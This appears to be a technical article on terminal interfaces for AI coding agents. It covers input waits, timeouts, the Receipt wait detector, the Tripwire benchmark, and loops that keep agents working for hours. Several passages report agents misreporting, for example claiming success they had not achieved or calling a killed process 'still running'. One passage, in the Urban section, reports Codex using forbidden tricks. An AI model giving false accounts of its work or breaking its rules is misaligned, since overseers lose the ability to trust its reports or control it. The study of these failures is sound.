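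Network connections can present the same problem. In capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles, a remote server may send a new challenge at every connection, so the agent must reply over the same connection. EnIGMA, a security agent based on SWE-agent, has special tools for this. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists `debug_add_breakpoint`, `connect_start` and `connect_sendline` among them. These keep a debugger or a connection open between steps while ordinary commands run as before. The CTF-Dojo researchers caution that a model that has these tools may not use them. A model can also write a short program that connects, reads the challenge and replies, if it already knows what form the challenge will take.

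Full-screen programs have the least reliable substitutes. `top` has a batch mode that prints the list of processes once, and a model can change a text file without opening `vim`. But if a vendor's setup program offers only a full-screen menu, using it requires sending arrow keys through a live terminal.

An agent limited to separate commands can still get a live terminal if tmux is installed, because it can start one itself:

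```
tmux new-session -d -s debug 'gdb ./server'
tmux send-keys -t debug 'break parse_header' Enter
tmux capture-pane -p -t debug
```

The first command starts the debugger in a background session, the second sends it keystrokes, and the third prints the screen. Each command ends immediately, so a harness that waits for every process to end can run them, as long as it doesn't kill background processes. Conversely, an agent in a live terminal can close the input of a single command by adding `< /dev/null`. Each design allows the other's methods, so the difference is in the default. For ordinary software work, separate commands are the better default, and the agent can open a session when a program requires one.

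### How a queued keystroke answers an unseen question

A live terminal also creates a failure of its own. Terminus 2 lets the model send several commands at once, each with its own delay. Take the migration script that asks whether to drop and rebuild the database. A model that expects no question might send this batch:

```
{"keystrokes": "./migrate.sh\n", "duration": 1.0}
{"keystrokes": "cd ..\n", "duration": 0.1}
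```

The harness types the first line, and the shell starts the script. Within a second the script displays its question and waits. When the delay runs out, the harness types `cd ..` and presses Enter. A terminal delivers input to whichever program is reading, which is now the script. The script takes `cd ..` as the reply. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it then rebuilt the database. The model receives the screen only afterward, when the question has already been answered. The directory hasn't changed either, because the shell never received the `cd`.

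People make the same mistake when they type ahead of a slow program, but they are usually watching the screen, whereas the model chose both lines before the script started. A persistent shell can fail this way too, if the harness feeds commands to it through the same input that programs read. Separate commands avoid this failure because Bash receives `./migrate.sh; cd ..` as an argument and runs the `cd` itself. The script gets end of file instead of `cd ..`, which is no better for this script.

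Yang and colleagues tested how often a live terminal helps with such questions by running Terminus 2 on 25 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in whether a program asks a question before the requested action. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the model, Terminus 2 completed all 25 tasks that had no question and 17 of the 25 that had one. In three of the eight failures, the agent reported success.

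The same model in mini-SWE-agent, with closed input, completed 33 of 45 runs (73%) on the first 15 of these tasks when they contained the question, compared with 68% for Terminus 2. Being able to type an answer brought this model no clear gain, even though Terminus 2's larger set of tasks included programs such as the text editor `nano` and a menu dialog. The sets of tasks differ and the numbers are small, so the results don't show that closed input is better. A newer model might well queue keystrokes more carefully, and some of the eight failures may have had causes other than queued keystrokes.

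Sending one command at a time prevents most of these accidents. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt for the first version of Terminus allowed batches only for commands expected to finish almost instantly. This precaution requires more model calls and still relies on the model's guess about which commands are safe to batch. A harness can enforce the order itself by holding back the next keystroke until the model has seen the question. Receipt does this, and Terminus 2 completed all 25 tasks with it.

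### How often commands fail to return

Yang and colleagues also measured how often commands were unfinished when the harness reported to the model, using 39 Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions that recorded each shell call. A call counted as "not returned" if it timed out, was terminated, moved to the background, or was still running when the harness checked.

| Interface | Calls not returned | Trials with such a call | Calls observed | Submissions |
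|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal multiplexer | 6.0% | 56.1% | 205,500 | 12 |
| Pseudo-terminal | 6.6% | 40.2% | 51,924 | 3 |
| Persistent shell | 2.3% | 21.8% | 60,074 | 5 |
| Pipes | 0.7% | 8.5% | 138,587 | 19 |

The multiplexer group consists of harnesses like Terminus 2, and the pipe group consists of harnesses like Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Commands failed to return almost nine times as often under a multiplexer as under pipes. But the submissions used different harnesses, prompts and models, and nobody randomly assigned the same model to one interface or another, so the table can't show whether live terminals make agents get stuck.

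The harnesses also return output at different times. Terminus 2 reports after a delay the model chooses, one second by default, whereas Claude Code waits up to two minutes before it moves a command to the background. If a build takes 20 seconds and the model checks on it after 10, it counts as not returned under the multiplexer, while the same build would count as an ordinary success under pipes. The Terminus 2 prompt explicitly encourages such early checks, so many of these waits are deliberate.

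Few of the unfinished calls could have been waiting for input. The percentages amount to roughly 18,000 calls that had not returned, and even if all 1,345 input waits from the three benchmarks had occurred here, they would explain only about one in thirteen. The low figure for pipes doesn't measure success, because a false return counts as returned.

An agent with a live terminal may also fail to answer a question it can see. Yang and colleagues ran Terminus 2 on 38 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in which earlier agents had waited for input. In 13 trials, a program was still waiting for a reply when the trial ended.

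### The same model in two harnesses

Comparing one model's scores under two harnesses at least removes differences between models. Terminal-Bench 2.1, now archived, is useful for this because it listed six models under both Terminus 2 and the harness of the company that made the model. The instructions on Terminal-Bench's *Run* page now name version 4.1, but the results published with version 3.0 are less useful here because they come only from Codex, Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent.

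| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's own harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | +3.6 |

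Most of the differences are barely larger than the margin of error, which is 2 to 3 points for each score. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did somewhat better in their own harnesses, while Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better in Terminus 2. In a later copy of the leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, most of these scores differ by less than a point, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 66% in both harnesses.

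The gaps were much larger for some earlier models. Snorkel AI, a data company that also publishes benchmarks, lists GPT-5.4 at 77.3% in Codex CLI and 54.8% in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini at 66.1% and 36.9%. A live terminal can do everything a separate command can, so limits on what the interface can do don't explain gaps of 22 points or more.

A likelier explanation is that a company builds its harness around its own models and may train the models on it. Merrill and Shaw raised the first of these possibilities when they introduced Terminus. Training can greatly change such scores. After Pi and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded Terminus 2 runs, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%. Those runs taught the model both how to solve terminal tasks and how to use the interface, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

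Faults in the tasks can even change which setup scores higher. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 58.0% in Claude Code. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that the developers then repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. On the repaired version, Claude Code led by 70.1% to 63.8%, although the terminal connection hadn't changed.

Engländer and colleagues tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. Terminus gives the model a live terminal, while SWE-agent's commands block until they finish. With Bash as the only working tool, the model solved 45.9% of the tasks in Terminus and 5.8% in SWE-agent. With a file-editing tool added, SWE-agent's score rose to 50.8%, although its commands still blocked. The harnesses also differ in their prompts and in how they shorten long output, so even the gap between the Bash-only scores is weak evidence about the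 effect of a live terminal.

mini-SWE-agent weakens the case for the terminal further. It too has no editing tool and waits for each command to finish, yet its project page reports more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model. Bug repair consists mostly of reading files, editing them and running tests, so it's the kind of work where separate commands should do well.

Terminal-Bench is a harder test for the design because its tasks include system administration and other work beyond code repair. Snorkel AI's copy of the version 2.1 leaderboard has one mini-SWE-agent entry, which used Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and succeeded in 76.2% of its attempts. The harness provides no live terminal, though the model could have opened a tmux session itself.

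## How can an agent tell a stuck command from a slow one?

A build that has printed nothing for a minute may be compiling, waiting for a package server or waiting for someone to type `y`. An agent can't tell which from the exit status, because a command doesn't have one until it finishes. A developer at the keyboard would remember how long the last build took, look at the screen and decide whether to press Control-C. In an unattended run, most harnesses rely on a time limit instead.

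### Total time, silence and early return

A limit on total time ends a command that runs longer than a set period. The Unix program `timeout` does this for a single command. According to GNU's *timeout*, the default signal is TERM, which asks the command to end. Some programs ignore TERM or take a long time to clean up after it, so `timeout` can then send KILL, which no program can ignore.

A silence timeout restarts whenever the command prints something, so an hour-long build can keep running if it reports each file it compiles. But a program can be silent and still be working. Python buffers its output when it writes to a pipe, so a script that reports its progress every second may appear to print nothing for minutes. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* sets a variable that turns this buffering off. A command like `make | tail` also prints nothing until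 `make` ends. The tool instructions in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) therefore tell the model to send the output of long commands to a file and read it afterward.

An early return, which leaves the command running, loses no work, but the model has to come back for the result.

Yang and colleagues tested the defaults of eight harnesses on Linux:

| Harness | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
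|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 seconds in total | the harness sends KILL |
| OpenCode | 120 seconds in total | the harness sends TERM |
| Gemini CLI | 300 seconds without output | the harness sends TERM |
| Codex CLI | 10 seconds | the tool call returns |
| Claude Code | 120 seconds | the command moves to the background |
| Terminus 2 | none | the model looks again after a delay it chooses |
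| Goose, Aider | none | the harness keeps waiting |

Most of these are only defaults. For example, users can change Gemini CLI's 300 seconds with a setting that Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists.

A harness can also combine limits. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* kills a command after 60 seconds without output or 600 seconds in total. These limits would kill every web server, so the harness runs a command in the background if it matches any of 16 patterns for starting servers.

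Setting one limit can disable another. *AdaPRA* (2026), a study of data-science agents, describes a Bash tool that normally stops a command if it prints nothing for too long. If the model requests a large time limit, the tool turns off the silence limit and waits for the command to finish, so one slow command can use up the whole attempt. The model was told to write `timeout 600 python train.py` instead. If the training is still running after ten minutes, `timeout` kills it and returns status 124, and the model can try something simpler.

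### Thirty seconds or five minutes

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands overnight. Six stop and wait for input, 20 are builds that take four minutes each and print little, and the rest finish in seconds.

| | Limit of 30 seconds | Limit of 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost to the six waits | 180 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Builds killed | 20 | 0 |
| Time lost to killed builds | 600 seconds | 0 |

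The short limit loses less time, 780 seconds against 1,800, even counting the killed builds. But an agent that can't build its project probably can't finish its task, and half an hour is a small loss in an overnight run. Waits are also about ten times as common in this example as in the public trajectories, so the long limit would usually lose less time than this. Having no limit is much riskier, because the first wait could use up the rest of the night.

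The developer can also let the model set the time limit for each command, since it can often identify a slow command, such as a build, before running it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* does this for Terminal-Bench 2, where commands range from instant ones to test suites that run for several minutes. Its instructions to the model suggest 120 seconds when the model can't estimate the run time.

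If the harness returns control to the model after 30 seconds and leaves the command running, it kills no builds and the model can do other work. Over the night, 26 commands will still be running when control returns, and the model has to identify the six that will never finish on their own.

### Coming back for the result

When Claude Code moves a command to the background, it gives the model the time limit that applied, a task number and the path of the file that collects the output. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model can request up to ten minutes before this happens, or start a command in the background straight away.

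In unattended sessions, background commands have their own time limit, which is 30 minutes by default, or 10 if a script runs `claude -p` with the task as plain text. The model can request up to two hours when it starts the command. At the limit, Claude Code stops the command and gives the model the reason. Sessions opened in a local terminal have no such limit, so a three-hour training run could finish there but not in a headless session, unless the developer raises the two-hour maximum beforehand.

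An early return can also save money. Model providers briefly keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a prompt cache, which makes the next model call cheaper. In November 2026, Anthropic extended a three-minute limit to all cloud providers for commands run by background subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of the work). A command still running after three minutes moves to the background, whether it is stuck or just slow, so that the cache doesn't expire while it runs.

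The number of model calls a slow command needs also depends on how long the model can wait at each check. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* sets a default maximum of five minutes for a check on a background terminal in Codex, so a four-minute build may need only one check. The same build takes at least four model calls in Terminus 2, which limits each wait to 60 seconds.

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), a study that trains software agents, gives the model a "soft timeout", in which the tool returns the number −1 if the command is still running. No Unix program can return −1 as its exit status, so the model can't mistake the timeout for the program's result. The model can then fetch more output, type into the program or interrupt it.

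In Gemini CLI, a background command finishes silently unless the user changes a setting, so the model has to keep checking on it. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the tool returns the process IDs of background commands, which the model can use to check them.

### Checking whether a process is alive

A common check is `kill -0`, which sends no signal and only tests whether a process exists. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break ciphers, prompts the model to treat any command as long-running unless it is sure the command will finish within a few seconds. The model should start such commands in the background, save the process ID and later run a line that prints `RUNNING` or `DONE`.

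A process waiting for a `y` is still running, so it shows as `RUNNING`, just like one that is compiling. A process that crashed shows as `DONE`, just like one that succeeded. The model has to read the log to tell these cases apart, but a waiting program may not have written anything there.

Agents often check whether a process is still alive. Yang and colleagues found 2,910 commands that did only this in the six developers' logs, which cover 107 sessions over three months. That is about 36 for each of the 81 calls that ended at a time limit.

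Two annotators independently classified the calls with a timeout message and agreed closely. Both labeled 27 of the calls as polling loops, which did something like "check every ten seconds whether the build is done, and stop when it is". These loops timed out only because the build took longer than the limit. Killing the loop doesn't stop the build, but the agent has to start waiting again.

The 81 timeouts probably undercount the commands that ran long, because Claude Code usually moves a slow command to the background instead of ending it. The developers all worked for one company and could step in when something stalled. Still, a third of the timeouts in these logs came from agents waiting on purpose, so a timeout is weak evidence that a command is stuck.

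Anthropic offers a tool called Monitor as an alternative to polling. The model writes a small script that watches a log or a build, and Claude Code passes each line the script prints to the model. A watch lasts five minutes by default and can last up to 30, or up to 10 in a headless run with a single prompt. When it expires, the model gets a notice and can restart it.

### Processes that die without notice, and commands that never seem to end

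An agent can check on a command later only if the process survives. Yang and colleagues tested this on Windows with a program that logged its start, any signals it received, its normal exit and a heartbeat every two seconds. They had agents start the program in different ways and compared its log with what the agents knew.

In Claude Code, the program always finished when the main agent started it, even if it ran past the time limit. But when a subagent started it with the harness's own background mode, Claude Code killed it as soon as the subagent returned, 2 to 6 seconds into its 150-second run, and sent no notice. The program ran to the end if the subagent used the shell's `&` or `nohup` instead. Anthropic's documentation states that a command started by a foreground subagent stops when the subagent's run ends. An agent that delegates a long build to a subagent may therefore wait for a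 result that never arrives.

In headless Codex, a program that needed 100 seconds died after 10 to 14, while the agent reported that it was "still running". Most likely, the tool returned after ten seconds, the agent wrote its final message, and the program was killed when the session ended. A program started with `nohup` kept running after the session ended. These tests cover one version of each product, and both companies release new versions every few days or weeks, so the details may already be out of date.

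Memory problems can also end a command without explanation. On Linux, a developer can cap the memory that Claude Code's commands use. If they exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, and Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mention the cap. Claude Code can also end idle background commands when memory runs short, according to Anthropic's release notes.

The opposite error is to treat a running command as dead. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives an example from its own test harness. A command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out but kept running, completed its action and held up the agent for 45 seconds. If the model had retried after the timeout report, the action could have happened twice.

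Several users report harnesses that fail to detect when a command has ended. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user describes background commands that finish on screen but are still listed as `RUNNING`. The agent keeps checking until the user cancels it. In a Cursor forum thread, *Terminal hangs due to background process*, a script starts a server in the background and exits, but the agent's call doesn't return until the server stops, probably because the server keeps the output stream open and the harness waits for that stream to close.

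In *Linux*, another Cursor thread, the agent ran commands normally for hours, then `echo hello` never returned, though the same command worked in the editor's ordinary terminal. `echo` can't be slow, so the harness itself was stuck. Cursor's staff confirmed that they were tracking the problem and suggested restarting part of the editor or switching to an older terminal tool, but in an unattended run nobody would be there to do either. These individual bug reports don't show how common such faults are.

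Terminus 2 can get an exit status by running a separate command outside the tmux session. But as *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) notes, this doesn't reveal the status of anything the model typed earlier, so the model still has to judge those commands from the screen. A wrong guess can damage a file. According to the CryptanalysisBench prompt, if a program is still using the terminal when the model pastes a long file, the input buffer fills at about 4 kilobytes and the rest is lost without an error.

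### Looking for a prompt or for silence

A harness can try to recognize a question in the output. Yang and colleagues built two detectors that read the last 160 characters of a command's output, one using a set of rules and the other a small classifier. On 120 Linux invocations from Litmus that wait at a terminal, the rules flagged 66.7% and the classifier 68.3%. Text detectors fail when the question never reaches the output.

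A silence watchdog ends a command after a set time without output, so it doesn't have to interpret the command's prompts. Yang and colleagues tested watchdogs with limits of one, three and five seconds. The one-second version was fast, but it ended 82 of 119 control commands, none of which was waiting for input. These included long computations, sleeps and slow network connections. A longer limit ends fewer such commands but takes longer to catch the ones that are waiting for input.

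A watchdog can also fail to detect that a command is waiting for input. Some `npm` commands draw a moving spinner while they wait for an answer, and each frame counts as output. Under a limit like Gemini CLI's, the spinner could keep resetting the timer indefinitely.

### Receipt reads the wait from the kernel

To read the keyboard, a program requests input from the kernel through a system call, and the kernel suspends the program until input arrives. The kernel therefore has a record of what each suspended program is waiting for. Yang and colleagues built Receipt, a tool that reads this record and passes it to the model.

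Receipt wraps each shell command and keeps its input open without supplying an answer. Every 0.1 seconds it examines each thread (a strand of execution within a program) of the command and of the processes the command has started. It records three things: the system call the thread is in, the descriptors that call is waiting on, and how much processor time the thread has used. A descriptor is the number a program uses for an open file, pipe, terminal or network connection. A thread is a candidate for an input wait if it meets this condition:

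```
cand(t)  ⇔  s_t ∈ S_in   and   D_t ∩ C ≠ ∅   and   D_t ∩ F = ∅
```

`s_t` is the system call of thread `t`, and `S_in` is the set of calls that wait for input, such as `read` and `poll`. `D_t` is the set of descriptors the call is waiting on. `C` contains the inputs that Receipt controls, namely the command's input pipe and terminal. `F` contains descriptors that some other party could write to, such as a network connection. So the thread has to be waiting for input that only the agent's side can supply.

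A script waiting at `read answer` meets all three parts of the test. A download from a slow server fails the test because it is waiting on a network connection, which is in `F` but not in `C`. A compiler that is busy computing fails because it isn't in an input call. A chat program that waits for keyboard and network input together also fails, because a message from the network could wake it.

Receipt confirms the wait only if, for one second, the condition holds, the command prints nothing, and the thread uses at most five ticks of processor time (usually 0.05 seconds). Some programs, such as `sudo`, run another program in a new terminal and relay the input to it. Receipt adds that terminal to `C` and checks again.

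The model then receives a short report, called a receipt, which names the program and gives its last line of output as the likely question. The report also shows whether Receipt ended the command and marks anything the command did earlier as unverified, because a program may do part of its work before prompting for input. Receipt can stop only local processes, so anything the command started on another machine may continue.

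Receipt reported 102 of the 120 waits (85.0%), with a median delay of 1.1 seconds, and raised no false alarms on the 119 controls. Of the 18 it didn't report, three were `npm` commands with spinners. The other 15 ended or acted without waiting when Receipt launched them, so there was no wait to report. Excluding these, Receipt reported 102 of 105. They still matter to a user because a program that acts without waiting may do the wrong thing. With a pipe instead of a terminal, Receipt reported 89 of the 120 and raised one false alarm.

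The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has a similar inspector in its agent harness, but it checks only standard input, so it misses password prompts and other questions whose answers a program reads directly from `/dev/tty`. When Yang and colleagues checked the same 120 invocations after seven seconds, Receipt confirmed 37 waits that DeepSeek's inspector did not report, and the inspector reported one that Receipt did not confirm.

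The checks add little delay. Yang and colleagues added the detector to a commercial document-review agent as an opt-in feature, where it took a median of 0.11 milliseconds per shell call on Windows and 0.54 on Linux. It logged fewer than 1,600 calls there in October 2026, and the results measure only its speed.

### Putting the question before the answer

In a live terminal, detecting the wait isn't enough, because a keystroke that the model queued earlier can answer the question first. Receipt therefore controls when keystrokes reach the program. It delivers one only if this condition holds:

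```
c = |E|   and   (r = blocked  ⇒  seen)
```

`E` is the list of reports that Receipt has published, and `c` is the number the model has read, so the first part means the model has read them all. The second part means that if the program is blocked waiting for input, the model has already seen its question. If a new question appears while a keystroke is in the queue, Receipt holds the keystroke and shows the model both.

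Receipt doesn't interrupt a program while the model's batch still has input scheduled for it. Just before sending the interrupt signal, Receipt checks that the program is still in the same system call, since the program may have ended by itself. If a program requests more input right after the model has answered an earlier request, Receipt reports the new request instead of ending the program.

Receipt also checks whether the input matches the kind the program is reading. It uses the terminal's settings to determine whether that is an ordinary line, a hidden password, single keys or input to a full-screen display. If the model sends what looks like a shell command to a password prompt, Receipt holds the input and returns the reason. If the model sends it again, Receipt delivers it.

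Yang and colleagues checked these rules with model checkers, which are programs that try every possible order of events in a simplified version of a system. They defined seven orders that must never occur, such as a leftover keystroke reaching the shell after an interruption. The checkers found none of these with the rules in place, but found violations when the rules were removed. The simplified version treats Receipt's last check and its signal as one step, but on a real machine a program could end between them. Tests with real tmux sessions and processes also passed.

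### Tripwire: the same task with and without a question

To find out whether this information helps an agent finish its work, Yang and colleagues used the 25 task pairs on which Terminus 2 had failed eight of the tasks with a question. They call this benchmark Tripwire. The task with the question is the "trap" and the one without it is the "control", and both have the same instructions and the same hidden verifier. The migration script is one of the traps. Some of the others are:

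| Task | Control | Trap | Result of closed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | `find -exec` | `find -ok` | skips the deletion |
| Create a protected key | passphrase supplied | passphrase left out | creates a key without protection |
| Update website files | no existing files | files already exist | fails with an error |
| Amend a commit | editor set to `true` | editor set to `vim` | hangs |

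The main test used the first 15 pairs, five language models and mini-SWE-agent. Each model attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, which gives 225 trap runs per condition. Commands were limited to 30 seconds and runs to 30 steps. One condition closed the input, and another supplied a plain terminal where nobody typed. The other two used Receipt's detector and gave the model either the full report or only a one-line notice that the command had been interrupted.

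| Condition | Successes | False successes | Median run time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 seconds | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 seconds | 10.4 million |
| Receipt, one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 66 seconds | 7.8 million |
| Receipt, full report | 176 | 9 | 62 seconds | 7.9 million |

With the full report, agents succeeded in 78% of runs, compared with 68% under closed input, and false successes fell from 34 to 9. The full report also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the plain terminal, where the traps took 2.6 times as long as the controls. Closed input was still the fastest condition and used the fewest tokens, with the full report using about 80% more. Closed input took less time and fewer tokens partly because some agents stopped early, wrongly believing they had finished.

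False successes fell by 11.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 20.9. The interval is wide because there are only 15 tasks. Eight tasks improved, six showed no difference, and one got worse.

The benefit also varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded in 33 of 45 trap runs with closed input and in 40 with a plain terminal. Receipt didn't raise the number of successes above 40, with or without the full report, but it cut the median run from 111 seconds to 51. A simpler method, a message that pointed out a likely prompt when the 30-second limit ran out, led to 41 successes but was slower, at 109 seconds, because it had to wait for the limit. Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, did much better with the full report, which led to 40 successes and no false ones, than with the one-line notice, which led to 35 successes and 7 false ones.

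Yang and colleagues later ran three more models, which they used only for rankings and excluded from these totals. With closed input, the three models together had 66 successes and 33 false successes in 135 trap runs. With the full report, they had 94 successes and 9 false successes, and with the one-line notice, 102 and 6. The evidence that detecting and interrupting a wait helps is therefore fairly consistent across all eight models, but the evidence that the detailed report helps is weaker.

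Asking the agent to check its own work did little. When Yang and colleagues added an instruction to verify the goal before finishing, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's successes with closed input rose from 33 to 35 and its false successes fell from 6 to 5. A text classifier that read the finished trajectories also missed most false successes, catching only 6 of 34 when it could flag a tenth of all runs.

All five models in the main test are open-weight and date from 2024, far behind what people now use for unattended work. A current model might inspect a script before running it, or check the database afterward without being told. It might also add `-y` by habit and fall into the migration trap more quickly. Half of the tasks contain deliberate traps, while real questions are rare, so the results measure how agents handle a question, not how much time Receipt would save in an average night.

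Yang and colleagues also repeated the Terminus 2 test with Receipt added, again with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and one run per task.

| Condition | Trap successes | False successes | Control successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 alone | 17 of 25 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| With Receipt, one-line notice | 20 of 25 | 1 | 24 of 25 |
| With Receipt, full report | 25 of 25 | 0 | 25 of 25 |

Both versions with Receipt hold back queued keystrokes, so that rule alone doesn't explain the perfect score. The full report made the largest difference in the last five pairs, which include the `nano` editor, a menu and a passphrase prompt. In those pairs, the model completed all five tasks with the full report, two with the one-line notice and three without Receipt.

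The same researchers wrote the detector and the benchmark, so they could have chosen tasks that suit the detector. To guard against this, they stopped changing the detector before writing the last ten pairs. Terminus 2 with the full report completed all ten.

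## What keeps an agent working for hours, and how does it know the work is done?

An agent can stop after twenty minutes even if no command gets stuck, because a plain message from the model ends the turn. In an unattended run, an outer loop has to supply the next prompt, and it needs a way to decide when the work is finished.

### A script that types the next prompt

Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, describes a very simple outer loop. Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, wanted to turn a topology textbook into formal mathematics, in which a program can check every step of every proof. Codex wrote the definitions and proofs, and a proof checker named Megalodon tested them. At first Urban looked in every now and then and typed the next prompt by hand. In late December 2025 a short Bash script took over. Codex ran in a tmux session, and the script did the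 following:

```
every 60 seconds:
    save the text on the tmux screen
    if it matches the text saved 60 seconds earlier:
        type the standing prompt and press Enter
```

The prompt rarely changed. It told Codex to read the work rules in `CLAUDE.md`, follow them exactly and work as long as possible without stopping. Urban estimates that Codex received this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

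In those two weeks the project produced about 130,000 lines, and by January 4, 2026 it had reached 160,000 lines with more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems. The proof of the Tietze extension theorem alone takes over 10,000 lines. Urban paid about $100, half a month of a $200 subscription. A separate tool's estimate of what the same usage would cost at metered prices rose by almost $900 in about three days, so the project would have been far more expensive for someone paying by the token.

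An unchanged screen doesn't show why Codex stopped. It may have finished a piece of work, asked a question or run into an error, and the script types the same prompt in each case. That did little harm here because the textbook had more work than Codex could finish, and Codex had rules for choosing the next piece. Urban had also put Codex in a sandbox and given it full permissions. On a small job, the script would keep prompting Codex after the work was done.

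The script automated only the typing. Urban had chosen the textbook and the checker, kept backups outside the sandbox and revised the rules up to a 14th version. Several of the rules were responses to accidents. Codex once went back to an old version of the file and threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day of work, so the rules now require it to compare the length of each backup with the previous one and justify any decrease.

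Urban also stepped in to set priorities. On December 31 Urban told Codex to finish one proof and do nothing else. Codex then began trying tricks that the rules forbade, so Urban had to tell it to keep following the rules. In January Codex spent almost four hours adding 11 useless steps to the Tietze proof before it changed its approach. The script couldn't detect this because the screen kept changing.

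Codex shortens a long conversation by summarizing older parts, but twice it could no longer continue the session. Urban replaced the session file with a much smaller copy from December 18, and calls this workaround "likely an unsupported and dangerous trick".

### From the Ralph loop to goal commands

PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the fashion for such loops to Geoffrey Huntley, who in mid-2025 described the "Ralph Wiggum method", a Bash loop that gives an agent the same goal on every pass. A minimal version looks like this:

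```
while true; do
  claude -p "Read PLAN.md, do the next unfinished item, run the tests, update PLAN.md"
done
```

Each pass starts a new process with no memory of the last one, so any information the model needs has to be in the code or in `PLAN.md`. This avoids Urban's overgrown session and discards any mistaken idea that the agent didn't write into the plan. But `while true` keeps starting new passes after the last item is done, until the agent reaches the usage limit or the money runs out. PHP Architect advises setting a limit on the number of passes before starting.

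OpenAI and Anthropic turned the idea into commands in the spring of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a goal in Codex states what should be true at the end, how to check it, and which constraints must hold. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes the feature as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, which continues until Codex judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out.

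Two standing prompts control this loop (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI /goal*). The harness inserts the first at the end of each turn, with instructions to break the goal into testable parts and check each one against files, command output or test results. The second appears when the budget is nearly gone, with instructions to summarize progress instead of starting anything new. A goal can also end up blocked by something the agent can't fix (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*). The model that did the work also judges whether the goal has been achieved.

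Claude Code uses a second, smaller model to decide whether the work is done. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn this model reads the completion condition and the conversation and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a reason that guides the next turn. The loop also stops if the working model replies for several turns without using a tool, or if it hits an error that a person has to fix, such as an empty credit balance, but a rate limit doesn't end the loop.

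An operator who wants a firm limit on the whole job has to enforce it outside the goal, for example with a script that stops the process. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal's condition, but the small model judges that clause from the conversation, like the rest of the condition. And when someone resumes a session, Claude Code keeps the goal but resets the turn count, timer and token count to zero.

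### Runs that start on a schedule

A scheduled run starts at a set time, regardless of what the previous run achieved. In Claude Code, the `/loop` command repeats a prompt at intervals while a session is open, and cloud routines and desktop scheduled tasks run without an open session.

Holloran runs five daily sessions on eight repositories. Before each one, a script loads the credentials and checks how much of the usage allowance is left. The agent then rebuilds its task list from the repositories, starting with any main branch that fails its tests, then proposed changes with failing checks, Holloran's review comments, and finally open issues. Most of the state that has to carry over between sessions is therefore in the code and its issue tracker, which the agent would have to read anyway.

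The agent also keeps files of questions waiting for Holloran and notes on what broke, why, and what to do next time. After five months there were 98 notes, some of them correcting earlier ones. A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong idea in a single session, because later runs may rely on it. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends a similar arrangement for a single long job, with one file for the plan, another for status and decisions, and tests after every milestone.

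One of Holloran's runs in November produced 36 proposed changes, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. Holloran chose which run to report, so this result doesn't give a success rate for the five months.

| Loop | What starts the next pass | What carries over | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban's script | 60 seconds without a change on the screen | conversation and files | a person |
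| Ralph loop | the last process exits | files | a cap, if the user sets one |
| Codex goal | the turn ends | conversation and files | the model's own judgment, a blocked task or the token budget |
| Claude Code goal | the turn ends | conversation and files | a second model's verdict, or an error that needs a person |
| Scheduled run | the clock | repositories, notes and open questions | each run ends separately, and the schedule continues |

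### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is

```
0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
```

For 1,000 steps the chance is about 1 in 23,000. By this formula, Urban's project should have been hopeless.

The formula leaves out recovery. If the agent makes an error with probability `e` at each step, but notices and repairs a share `r` of its errors, its chance over `n` steps becomes

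```
(1 − e(1 − r))^n
```

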